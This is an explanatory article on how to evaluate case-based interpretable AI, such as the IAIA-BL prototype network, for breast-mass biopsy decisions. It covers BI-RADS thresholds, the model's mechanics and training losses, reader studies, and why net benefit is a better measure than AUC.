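# Do case-based explanations improve biopsy decisions? How to test interpretable clinical AI

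## The biopsy decision and the case for showing similar cases

A case-based explanation supports an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output by showing past cases, or parts of them, that resemble the new case and have a known diagnosis. Developers of AI for medical images have proposed using such explanations to help with the frequent and difficult decision in radiology of whether a suspicious finding on a breast X-ray calls for a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle. The clinician sees the system's estimate beside similar images from earlier patients, with their diagnoses. Whether this display improves clinicians' decisions has to be tested, and the test requires some knowledge of how the decision is normally made.

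### From mammogram to pathology

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms, either as flat digital images or as tomosynthesis, which reconstructs the breast in thin slices. If the radiologist sees something that needs a closer look, the woman returns for further views and often an ultrasound. One common finding is a mass, a solid-looking lesion that takes up space and bulges outward.

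The radiologist then assigns a category from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's vocabulary and category scale for reporting breast images. Categories 1 and 2 (nothing found, or a clearly benign finding) send the woman back to routine screening. Category 0 means that the examination is incomplete, and category 6 that an earlier biopsy has already proved cancer. The biopsy decision falls in the categories between, for which the University of Maryland Medical System's *Understanding Your BI-RADS Report* gives patients these next steps:

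| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Probably benign | Below 2% | Imaging again at six months, monitoring for two years |
| 4A | Low suspicion | 2–10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | 10–50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | 50–95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | At least 95% | Biopsy |

The College issued a new edition of BI-RADS in late 2025 but kept the overall structure of the categories (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026, *BI-RADS v2025*).

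A biopsy usually takes several samples. In the German screening unit that *Lesions of “uncertain malignant potential” in the breast (B3)* describes, doctors took three to five cores under ultrasound guidance, or 12 to 16 with a vacuum-assisted needle under X-ray guidance. A pathologist examined the tissue and graded it from B1 to B5. Grade B3 covers lesions of uncertain malignant potential, so a biopsy result is not always a yes or no. Anyone who evaluates an AI system against biopsy results needs a rule for B3 lesions before the results come in.

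### The 2% threshold and the benign majority

Radiologists in the United States recommend a biopsy for every lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, use this rule as the starting point for their case-based model of breast masses. The 2% threshold is a convention. Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Usefulness of presentation of similar images in the diagnosis of breast masses*, report that a Japanese guideline modelled on BI-RADS lets category 3 include lesions with roughly a 2–10% chance of cancer, many of which would be biopsied in Chicago.

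With a threshold this low, most biopsies have to come back benign. If 100 women each have a mass with a 5% chance of being cancer, all 100 get a biopsy and about 95 of them have no cancer, even though the radiologist followed the rule correctly every time.

American data support this. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, followed 2.3 million screening examinations from 2011 to 2018. Out of every 1,000 tomosynthesis screens, about 83 led to a recall, 16 to a biopsy recommendation and 14 to a biopsy, and 5 of those biopsies found cancer. About 64% of biopsies therefore found no cancer, compared with 68% for two-dimensional digital mammography. *Mammographic Screening in Routine Practice* (Conant, 2023) reports about 70% for both techniques, based on 2.5 million screens between 2014 and 2020. (Two of Conant's co-authors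 work for Hologic, which makes mammography equipment.) Both studies count masses together with other findings, such as calcifications. *Suspicious Ultrasound-Occult Non-Calcified Mammographic Masses, Asymmetries, and Architectural Distortions* gives a figure for masses alone, from a smaller and more selected sample. Of 126 suspicious masses that ultrasound did not show, 89 were benign. Common benign diagnoses include fibroadenomas (harmless solid growths), cysts and inflammation.

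The threshold probably does not account for all of it. Among the radiologists whom Onega and colleagues could assess individually on tomosynthesis, the middle half found cancer in 29% to 43% of their biopsies. Some of that spread may come from differences between their patients, but some may come from differences in judgement, which a decision aid could improve.

The threshold also limits what an AI system can usefully tell a radiologist. To spare a woman a biopsy, the advice has to lower her estimated risk of cancer from above 2% to below it. Advice that a lesion is "probably benign" in the everyday sense, say with a 10% chance of cancer, doesn't change the decision. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this that a model has to show its reasoning to change what clinicians do. But their premise shows only that a verdict of malignant or benign is too coarse. A probability alone might be enough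 if it were reliable at the low end of the scale. Studies should therefore test what the explanation adds to the probability.

### Why the edge of a mass matters

Much of a radiologist's estimate depends on the margin, the edge where the mass meets the surrounding tissue. The College's *BI RADS Summary Form Mammography* defines four kinds. A circumscribed margin is sharp along at least 75% of its length. An obscured margin is sharp where visible, but overlapping glandular tissue hides at least 25% of it. An indistinct margin is unclear along some or all of its length, and a spiculated margin has lines radiating from it.

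Fuzzy or radiating edges are the best predictor of cancer in a mass and the first thing radiologists look for, according to *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (2022), Duke Pratt School of Engineering's account of the model by Barnett and colleagues. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* reports on 258 masses with pathology results. Of the 92 spiculated masses, 89 were malignant, as were 10 of the 102 circumscribed ones. More than half of the masses in that series were cancers, so both shares would be lower in ordinary screening. The ten circumscribed cancers still matter because a resemblance to benign cases would be misleading for those patients.

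The label for a mass's margin can depend on the imaging method and the edition of BI-RADS. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025), radiologists call a mass circumscribed if its edge seems obscured on a flat mammogram but turns out sharp on tomosynthesis. The manual also drops one of the five margin terms for mammograms, "microlobulated", and moves those masses to "indistinct". An AI system that draws its comparison cases from image archives with older labels may therefore rely on a category that current reports no longer use.

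### Measuring a decision

Suppose a radiologist estimates the probability of cancer for each of ten masses. Pathology later shows that four were malignant, with estimates of 90%, 60%, 30% and 1.5%. The six benign masses had estimates of 40%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 0.5%. At the 2% threshold, seven masses go to biopsy.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers sent for biopsy, here three out of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of benign masses not sent for biopsy, here two out of six, or 33%. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four cancers and six benign masses make 24 pairs. The cancer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19/24, or 0.79.

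Changing a single score can raise the AUC to 20/24, or 0.83, whether or not it changes a biopsy decision. Two different changes prompted by an explanation would each have this effect. If the radiologist raises the score for one cancer from 30% to 50%, no patient's care changes, because that mass was already going to biopsy. If the radiologist instead lowers the score for a benign mass from 3% to 1%, one woman avoids a biopsy.

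Accuracy also depends on which decision is being measured. Onega and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92% for tomosynthesis screening, but those figures are for the recall decision across all screened women, most of whom have nothing to find. The biopsy decision concerns lesions that already look suspicious, so we should not expect a specificity of 92% there.

Researchers usually test whether an aid changes clinicians' judgements with a reader study, in which clinicians (readers) judge the same cases under different conditions. In the American half of the study by Muramatsu and colleagues, ten readers, from residents to an attending radiologist with 13 years of experience, rated 100 masses, half of them malignant, from 0 (definitely benign) to 1 (definitely malignant). They rated each mass again after seeing similar images with known diagnoses. Their average AUC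 rose from 0.915 to 0.924. The readers gave confidence ratings rather than biopsy recommendations, so we can't tell from the AUC alone how many biopsies the images would have prevented or added.

### What appears on the screen

The simplest output of a diagnostic AI system is a score alone, such as a 30% chance of malignancy. A heatmap adds a coloured overlay marking the image regions said to have influenced the score. A case-based explanation adds comparisons with other cases. Muramatsu and colleagues showed the unknown mass between four benign and four malignant reference masses, without any AI verdict. IAIA-BL, the model by Barnett and colleagues, marks part of the new mass, shows a similar part of a stored training image, and reports scores for margin type and for malignancy.

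Cynthia Rudin, a Duke computer scientist who helped develop the model, compares the three kinds of output to three house appraisers, according to Duke's Pratt School of Engineering. The first gives only a price. The second says that the roof and backyard mattered. The third explains that the copper roof and pool resemble those of particular houses nearby, and says how much they added to the price.

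A heatmap that highlights the rim of a breast mass can look the same whether the model treated the rim as smooth or spiculated, and the radiologist needs to know which. A matching patch from a spiculated cancer at least gives the radiologist a specific comparison to dispute.

### The hope and the worry

Radiologists learn from cases in training, in textbooks and at work, so they already know how to use similar images as evidence. A number alone gives them little evidence to judge. Muramatsu and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with computer-estimated probabilities of cancer, readers improved with the computer's help, but many still did worse than the computer alone. They suggest this may be because the readers could not see the evidence behind the number and so did not know when to follow it.

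Barnett and colleagues want the radiologist to check whether the system's output is plausible and overrule it when necessary. Their first attempt, which applied an existing case-based method without changes, reached high accuracy on validation images but relied on medically irrelevant regions. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this fault. The developers caught it because they were looking for faults, and a radiologist with a full worklist may be less likely to notice one.

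Showing similar cases may persuade readers without informing them. The cases are similar in appearance, so a cancer that looks benign will tend to be shown with benign-looking cases. Muramatsu and colleagues met this problem in an earlier reader study, where the average AUC hardly changed. When a benign mass looked malignant, or a malignant one looked benign, the reader's first judgement was likely to be wrong, and similar images could only reinforce it. They add that any computer-aided diagnosis can have this effect. For their next study, they removed confusing cases from the reference archive and left the most difficult masses out of the test set. A clinic can also remove confusing cases from its archive, but it cannot exclude patients with difficult masses.

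Radiologists may also trust a display that mimics their own reasoning, whether or not its advice is right. Making clinicians more confident doesn't help patients if they still send the same women to biopsy, and it does harm when a clinician becomes surer that a cancer is benign.

### Three separate questions

Joseph Lo, a radiology professor at Duke and another of the model's developers, told the university that algorithms should work, explain themselves and show examples, and that in this way "the AI is helping to make better decisions". His remark combines three claims that require different evidence.

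Researchers can test the model's accuracy by comparing its output with pathology results, without having clinicians use it. According to Duke, IAIA-BL did as well as models that don't explain their output, but it did not outperform radiologists.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the model's output. Barnett and colleagues claim that their model's explanations have fidelity by design, because the model calculates its prediction from the same comparisons it shows on the screen. They contrast this with post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes afterward for a model whose own reasoning is not readable. However, an explanation can be faithful even when the computation it describes is a bad one.

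Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether they make better decisions, and Duke's team was still planning its reader study when the university announced the model in January 2022. Even an accurate model with a faithful explanation won't change any biopsy decisions if the radiologist still puts every lesion's chance of malignancy above 2%. Readers can also improve without an AI verdict. In the study by Muramatsu and colleagues, they were shown only other patients' masses for comparison, and their ratings got slightly better.

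## How a system finds and shows similar cases

Muramatsu and colleagues use similar-image retrieval, which searches an archive for diagnosed cases that look like the new one. IAIA-BL, the Duke model, is a prototype network, which stores parts of training images, called prototypes, and compares them with every new image. Hiding the similar images in a retrieval system doesn't change any AI score shown beside them, but IAIA-BL can't produce a score without its prototypes.

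### Searching an archive

A retrieval system needs a way to measure how similar two masses are. Some earlier systems chose reference cases by their predicted diagnosis and others by measured image features, but neither method guarantees that a radiologist would find the cases similar. Muramatsu and colleagues therefore trained an artificial neural network to predict radiologists' similarity ratings from numbers describing each mass's shape, contrast and margin. The ratings came from an earlier study, in which radiologists rated 300 pairs of masses by their overall impression for diagnosis. The trained network can rate pairs that no radiologist has compared.

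The archive held 429 malignant and 480 benign masses from a public collection of American mammograms. For each new mass, the system discarded every mass whose diameter differed by more than 50%. It then scored the remaining benign and malignant masses separately for similarity. The screen showed four of each, and a button brought up four more of each.

The researchers chose the four images for each test case from its ten best matches, so that no image would appear more than five times across the 100 cases. Readers therefore didn't always see the four closest matches, although the researchers had told them in the instructions that they would. The difference is probably small, but anyone who evaluates a retrieval tool should check that the instructions describe the selection rule accurately.

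The screen always shows four benign and four malignant cases, so the reader can't learn anything from the count and has to judge which group looks more like the new case. If the new case is an obviously spiculated cancer, the archive may have no benign mass that looks much like it, but the system still shows four benign masses. For this reason, Muramatsu and colleagues call the displayed cases "reference images".

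A system could instead show the eight closest cases whatever their diagnosis and let the reader count the cancers. But 47% of the masses in this archive were malignant, a larger share than in routine screening, so the count would tend to overstate the risk. Even if the archive had the same share of cancers as the clinic, the count wouldn't help much near the 2% threshold. If masses of a certain appearance have a 5% risk, eight of them will include no cancer about two times in three (0.95⁸ = 0.66). The reader would then see eight benign cases, just as they would for most masses with a 1% risk.

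### ProtoPNet and the similarity score

IAIA-BL is based on ProtoPNet, a bird classifier introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). ProtoPNet is a network that identifies 200 species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs.

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional neural network, which passes the photograph through successive layers of filters. The result is a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the photograph. The grid for birds is 7 cells by 7. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, so the network can compare it with any cell. It subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives a squared distance d, which is 0 when patch and prototype are identical. A formula then turns the distance into a similarity score:

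s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a very small constant that keeps the score finite when d is 0. With natural logarithms, and with ε small enough to ignore, three distances work out as follows:

| Squared distance d | (d + 1) / d | Similarity score s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.22 |

The score drops fast at short distances and very little at long ones. Increasing the distance from 0.1 to 1 lowers the score by 1.7 points, while increasing it from 1 to 4 lowers it by less than half a point. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a stored example of its own species' head (a distance of about 0.02) and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head (about 0.31).

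For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest score on the grid. It then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. A match to one of the species' own prototypes raises the sum, and at the start of training, a match to any other prototype lowers it. ProtoPNet also enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph to make a heatmap that shows where the match lies.

Training alternates between three steps. The first adjusts the filters and prototypes together so that each training image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to a prototype of another species. The second, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. This allows the system to show the prototype as a picture, since until then it is only a list of numbers. The third step tunes the weights of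 the sum.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks of this kind, lists three reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but can't guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful, and on mammograms some of them weren't.

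### Confounding and the fine-annotation loss

When Barnett and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on mammograms, it stored patches of healthy tissue as prototypes of a spiculated margin. It then used resemblance to healthy tissue to decide whether a new mass was spiculated. The labels gave each mass's margin type but not the margin's location, so any patch that helped classify the training images could become a prototype.

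This is an example of confounding, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer. Barnett and colleagues also mention the type of X-ray equipment and the density of the breast, which is related to the patient's age. A model that depends on the equipment may fail at a hospital with different machines. Density is a subtler problem because age is relevant to cancer risk, but a radiologist who has already accounted for age would count it twice by using the model's result.

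To prevent confounding, a radiologist on the team marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 training images. The researchers then added a penalty, the fine-annotation loss, to the quantity that training minimises. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, give a compact version of it. For one annotated image it amounts to:

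Fine = Σ ‖m × A‖ (prototypes of the image's own margin type) + Σ ‖A‖ (all other prototypes)

A is a prototype's activation map, its grid of similarity scores enlarged to the size of the image. The mask m is 0 at every pixel the radiologist marked as relevant and 1 everywhere else, so multiplying A by m leaves only the similarity scores outside the marked area. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

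Suppose an image had only four pixels, with activations of 2, 1, 0 and 2, and the radiologist had marked the first two. A prototype of the correct margin type would incur a penalty of 2, from the last pixel alone, while a prototype of a different type would incur a penalty of √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3, from the whole image.

Fine annotations take a lot of work to make, so most training images had only a box around the lesion. For these images, the loss penalised activation outside the box. Each training step used 75 images with boxes and 10 with fine annotations.

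The penalty weight that Barnett and colleagues chose, 0.001, is a compromise. In their tuning experiments, prototypes strayed further from the marked areas with a weight of zero, and classification got worse with a weight of 0.002.

The loss controls where a prototype matches but not which feature it responds to, so a prototype could sit exactly on the margin and still respond to brightness instead of sharpness. The penalty for matching prototypes of other margin types may also be too strict, because some masses have mixed edges. Barnett and colleagues show an indistinct mass with a blurred right side and a sharp left side. The finished model matches the sharp side to circumscribed prototypes, which seems reasonable, but the loss would penalise that match on an annotated training image.

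### From image patches to a margin type

The input to IAIA-BL is a crop of the mammogram around the mass. Its filters come from VGG-16, a standard image network pre-trained on a large collection of photographs. Barnett and colleagues removed one of the steps that shrink the image, which gave them a grid of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, because the margin takes up only a small part of the picture. That makes 196 patches, each described by 512 numbers. The model compares every patch with each of its eleven prototypes, using ProtoPNet's formula. (It started with fifteen, and the researchers removed the duplicates.)

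ProtoPNet would keep only the highest of the 196 scores. IAIA-BL averages the top 5%, or nine patches after rounding down. This suits margins, which run all the way around a mass. Suppose one patch lies at a distance of 0.1 from a spiculated prototype and the next eight lie at a distance of 4. ProtoPNet's rule gives a score of 2.40 and IAIA-BL's gives 0.46, so a single chance resemblance no longer determines the score. Averaging may work less well for masses with spicules in just one spot. Barnett and colleagues found that it improved margin classification overall with the same training, possibly because each training image then adjusts the model through nine patches instead of one.

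A weighted sum converts the prototype scores into one score for each margin type. Training starts with a weight of +1 for prototypes of that type and −1 for all others. For example, suppose each type has one prototype, and the similarity scores are 2.40 for circumscribed, 0.69 for indistinct and 0.22 for spiculated. With the starting weights, the circumscribed margin score is 2.40 − 0.69 − 0.22 = 1.49, the indistinct score is −1.93 and the spiculated score is −2.87. The softmax, a standard formula that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1, then gives circumscribed a probability of about 96%.

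IAIA-BL can assign only these three margin types. Of the 1,136 images in the Duke dataset, Barnett and colleagues left out 579 with obscured margins, which usually call for more imaging, and 41 with microlobulated margins, which were too few to learn from. If a radiologist gives the model a mass with an obscured margin, the model will still assign it one of the three types.

### From a margin type to a chance of cancer

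The final step uses no comparison cases. It combines the three margin scores, as they stand before the softmax, into a malignancy score y, and converts y into a probability P:

y = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

P = σ((y − 155) / 100), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The following examples use the published coefficients but invented margin scores.

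Suppose a mass scores 10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and −10 for spiculated. Then y = −160 + 50 − 60 = −170, and P = σ(−3.25), or about 3.7%. The softmax probability of a circumscribed margin is above 99.99%, but the mass still goes to biopsy because 3.7% is over the 2% threshold. For P to drop below 2%, y has to fall below about −234, which requires a circumscribed score of just over 14 if the other two scores stay the same.

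Adding 5 points to each score gives 15, 0 and −5. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the margin probabilities stay the same. But y is now −270 and P is 1.4%, below the threshold. A screen that showed only the margin type and its probability would look identical for these two patients, although the model's estimate is above the biopsy threshold for one and below it for the other.

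The weight for indistinct margins looks odd because it is negative, so a higher indistinct score lowers the estimated risk. Barnett and colleagues describe the equation as consistent with medical knowledge, with high circumscribed or indistinct scores pointing to a benign lesion. Yet Duke's announcement of the model named fuzzy edges among the best predictors of cancer. The discrepancy may arise partly because a mass with a high indistinct score will often have a low circumscribed score, which raises the estimated risk. For example, invented scores of −10 for circumscribed, 10 for indistinct and −5 for spiculated give a risk of 22%, compared with 3.7% in the circumscribed example. An evaluator should still ask a radiologist about the minus sign, which is possible only because the equation is short enough to read.

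Barnett and colleagues trained this last layer after the margin classifier was finished, so that the diagnoses could not bias the margin scores. As a result, the stored cases support the margin type but not the diagnosis. A radiologist who agrees that a new margin looks like the stored spiculated one has confirmed only that the margin is spiculated. The percentage also depends on coefficients fitted to a few hundred images, and the pictures on the screen don't help her check those coefficients.

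### What the radiologist sees

IAIA-BL's explanation shows, side by side, the highlighted part of the new mass, the matching stored patch, the whole training image that the patch comes from, and how much the match contributes to the margin score.

The highlighting can expose a mistake. In one example from Barnett and colleagues, the model classifies a spiculated mass as circumscribed. It highlights only the smooth edge at the top and fails to detect the spiculated part at the bottom. A radiologist who checks the lower edge can see the error, but nothing on the display directs her there.

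*A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists* (Mitra, Barnett and Rudin, 2023) presents a screen built for this output. It shows the full mammogram with a box around the mass, an enlarged crop, and a panel with the predicted margin, the model's confidence and the predicted malignancy. The reader has to press a button to open the explanation. A test of such a screen therefore needs to record whether each reader pressed it, because a reader who never did got the advice without the explanation.

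Feedback from a preliminary test showed that the two closest comparison cases were sometimes the same prototype with different areas highlighted. Mitra and colleagues considered this less helpful than two distinct cases, so they changed the display to replace the repeated prototype with its nearest neighbour among the other prototypes. They did not change how the score is calculated. The radiologist now sees two different cases, but the screen no longer shows exactly the comparisons that contributed most to the score.

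### Finer prototypes and more margin types

Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) observed in *FPN-IAIA-BL* that IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin, and sometimes the entire lesion, which left the detailed analysis to the user. Their version produces feature maps at several scales, from 14 by 14 cells to 56 by 56, and assigns each prototype to one scale. The finest map has 16 times as many cells as the coarsest, so a prototype can represent a much smaller detail.

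The new model also measures similarity differently, using cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. It then subtracts the average similarity over the whole image from the average of a prototype's best matches, so a pattern that occurs all over the image counts for little. If the best matches average 0.9, for example, the prototype scores 0.7 when the image average is 0.2, but only 0.1 when it is 0.8. Yang and colleagues also made the fine-annotation loss adjustable, with separate settings for each combination of prototype type and margin type.

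The model with finer prototypes was less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.88 for margin type, compared with 0.95 for IAIA-BL. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its larger network, which is harder to train. Their radiologists found the circumscribed and spiculated prototypes compelling, but the indistinct ones often matched tissue outside the lesion, the original fault that the loss was designed to prevent. The researchers suggest this happens because healthy breast tissue can also have soft boundaries. The model classifies the margin type but doesn't give a malignancy score, so on its own it can't place a patient above or below the biopsy threshold.

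*Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models* (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from three margin types to all five, including obscured masses, which made up about half of the original Duke images. It also evaluates how the fine-annotation loss and the averaging of the top patches affect performance. The five types follow the older edition of BI-RADS, so a hospital using the 2025 edition would have to merge the microlobulated and indistinct outputs before comparing them with its own reports.

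## Decide what counts as a better biopsy decision

Researchers testing a biopsy aid should choose the main outcome before collecting data, because the same readings can look better on one measure and worse on another. The options are the AUC of readers' malignancy ratings, sensitivity and specificity at the biopsy decision, the share of biopsies that find cancer, the calibration of readers' estimates, net benefit, and reading time. For a tool meant to improve biopsy decisions, net benefit calculated from the readers' own recommendations is the best main outcome, because it puts cancers found and unnecessary biopsies on one scale. The other measures help explain the result.

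### Why the AUC can rise without changing a biopsy

The AUC uses the whole rating scale, so it can detect small shifts in opinion and doesn't require an agreed threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They defend the AUC as a measure of discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate patients with a disease from those without it, and they reject the common complaint that it misleads when a disease is rare. But they add that no AUC is high enough to prove a model useful.

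In the earlier example with ten masses, the AUC rose slightly without changing a biopsy, and the same can happen with a very large rise. Suppose a reader gives 50 cancers and 50 benign masses a 30% chance of malignancy each, for an AUC of 0.5. With the help of similar cases, she then gives each cancer 95% and each benign mass 5%, for a perfect AUC of 1. All 100 women still have a biopsy. Barnett and colleagues say the same of their own model: whether it puts a mass at 5% or 95%, the patient's management doesn't change. (The estimate can matter later. If the biopsy of a mass rated 95% comes back benign, the radiologist has reason to suspect that the needle missed.)

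The AUC can also stay the same while decisions change, since it depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of an ovarian tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against extensive surgery. Similarly, a mammogram reader who sees many benign comparison cases might halve all her estimates. Her AUC would stay the same, but every mass she had put between 2% and 4% would drop below the 2% threshold.

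A reader study should therefore ask for both the probability and the decision. Researchers who infer the decision from the rating may get it wrong, because a reader can write "10%" and still recommend follow-up instead of a biopsy. A reader who does this often is probably using the scale to express confidence, so her ratings can't be treated as probabilities.

### Two errors of unequal weight

Sensitivity and specificity at the biopsy decision measure missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies separately, but they don't show how to weigh one against the other. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, ask which test a doctor should use if a new one has 10% more specificity and 5% less sensitivity than the old, a choice that can't be made from those two percentages alone.

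A common shortcut is the Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that it treats the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine. Among 1,000 masses, 300 of them cancerous, each missed cancer lowers sensitivity by 1/300 and each benign biopsy avoided raises specificity by 1/700. Avoiding just over two benign biopsies therefore offsets one missed cancer in the index.

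A clinic can easily calculate the share of its biopsies that find cancer, because every biopsied lesion has a pathology result. It can then compare that share with national figures, such as the 36% that Onega and colleagues found for tomosynthesis. But a radiologist who biopsied only the most obviously spiculated masses would find cancer in nearly all her biopsies while missing other cancers.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give an invented example in which 25 of 100 men who are candidates for a prostate biopsy have high-grade cancer. If doctors biopsy only the men with a high level of a new blood marker, they do 72 biopsies and find 22 of the cancers. Compared with biopsying all 100 men, the share of biopsies that find high-grade cancer rises from 25% to 31%, and 25 men without high-grade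 cancer avoid a biopsy, but three men with it are missed. For a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, using the marker is worse than biopsying everyone.

### Deriving net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a method that weighs false alarms against missed disease using the probability at which a patient would choose treatment. They assume that this threshold reflects how she weighs the two errors.

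Call the benefit of biopsying a cancer B and the harm of biopsying a benign mass H. If a mass has probability q of being cancer, a biopsy brings an average gain of qB − (1 − q)H. At the threshold p, the patient is indifferent, so the gain is zero and H/B = p/(1 − p). With a threshold of 2%, that is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. An unnecessary biopsy counts for 1/49 as much as a cancer found. Setting B to 1 and averaging over n lesions gives:

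Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of cancers that readers send to biopsy, and FP (false positives) is the number of benign lesions they send.

Take 1,000 lesions, 300 of them malignant. Biopsying all of them gives 300/1,000 − (700/1,000)/49 = 0.2857. Now suppose that an aid leads readers to spare 100 women with benign lesions a biopsy, but that they also miss either one cancer or three:

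| | Biopsy all | Spare 100, miss 1 | Spare 100, miss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 1,000 | 899 | 897 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Specificity | 0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Share finding cancer | 30.0% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| Net benefit | 0.2857 | 0.2868 | 0.2848 |

The share of biopsies that find cancer and the Youden index rise in both cases, but net benefit rises with one missed cancer and falls with three. The 0.001 gain in net benefit is worth about as much as finding one more cancer per 1,000 lesions without any extra benign biopsies.

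The break-even point is one missed cancer for every 49 benign biopsies spared, so sparing biopsies is worthwhile if fewer than 2% of the lesions that readers newly leave alone are cancers. If the aid spares 100 benign biopsies, missing one cancer meets this threshold (1 in 101, or 1%), but missing three does not (3 in 103, or 2.9%). Biopsies that the aid adds are likewise worthwhile if more than 2% of them find cancer.

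In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit for any predictive model in medicine, along with the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the model's estimates for patients with and without the disease. A reader study also needs measures of reliance, because net benefit doesn't measure whether readers reached their decisions by following the AI.

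### Who should set the exchange rate

The figure of 49 follows from the 2% convention by arithmetic, so it is only as well justified as the convention. The right figure also depends on what happens to the cancers that readers miss. A woman in BI-RADS category 3 has imaging again after six months, so a missed cancer will often mean a delayed diagnosis. In a clinic where many women don't return for follow-up, a missed cancer does more harm and the threshold should be lower. Radiologists have to weigh the harm of missed cancers against the discomfort, anxiety and cost of a biopsy.

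The exchange rate between missed cancers and unnecessary operations can determine whether a model does more good than harm. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 women who were due for surgery, using a threshold of 10% to choose between extensive and conservative operations. The model put 316 women below the threshold, 20 of whom had a malignant tumour. Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, it spared 296 women a larger operation than they needed but missed 20 who needed it. At a 10% threshold, one missed cancer offsets nine unnecessary operations, so the benefit of sparing 296 women equals the harm of missing about 33 cancers, which is more than the 20 missed. If one missed cancer offset 49 unnecessary operations, the benefit would equal the harm of missing only six, and the same decisions would do more harm than good.

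Rates this high are hard to judge by intuition. Secin, Bianco and colleagues (2008), in *Is it necessary to remove the Seminal Vesicles completely*, evaluated a rule for leaving these glands in place during prostate surgery. They concluded that surgeons shouldn't use the rule if leaving cancer behind is at least 75 times worse than removing the glands unnecessarily. But they found this threshold hard to interpret because the evidence on both harms was uncertain, and called for a more formal decision analysis.

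Vickers and colleagues think researchers need only a reasonable range of thresholds, which they can get by asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. Plotting net benefit across that range gives a decision curve. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from different countries arrived at a range of 5% to 40%. Vickers and colleagues see no need to involve patients directly in choosing the range, since it is meant to cover differences in their preferences. But doctors can misjudge what patients would accept. Women who have had a benign biopsy or whose cancer was found late could tell researchers whether the range is realistic.

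The tool's developers shouldn't choose the range of thresholds alone, because a higher threshold favours any tool that reduces biopsies. Sparing 100 biopsies but missing three cancers is a bad trade at a 2% threshold but a good one above about 2.9%. A sensible plan is to use 2% for the main analysis, since American readers already follow that rule, and to name a range, such as 1% to 5%, in the study protocol.

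### Adjusting for the mix of cases

Reader studies often contain a larger share of cancers than a clinic would see. Half of the masses were malignant in the study by Muramatsu and colleagues, for example. Researchers can adjust for this with another form of the equation, from *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

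Prevalence is the share of lesions that are malignant, and w is the odds at the threshold, here 1/49. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method to case-control studies, in which researchers select patients with and without the disease separately.

We can also use the equation to judge the test with 10 percentage points more specificity and 5 points less sensitivity. Among 1,000 lesions with 300 cancers, the new test would miss 15 more cancers and avoid 70 biopsies of benign lesions. Avoiding 70 biopsies is worth missing only 1.4 cancers, so the old test is better. If only 30 of the 1,000 lesions were malignant, the new test would be slightly better, because it would miss 1.5 more cancers on average and avoid 97 biopsies, which is worth missing about two cancers.

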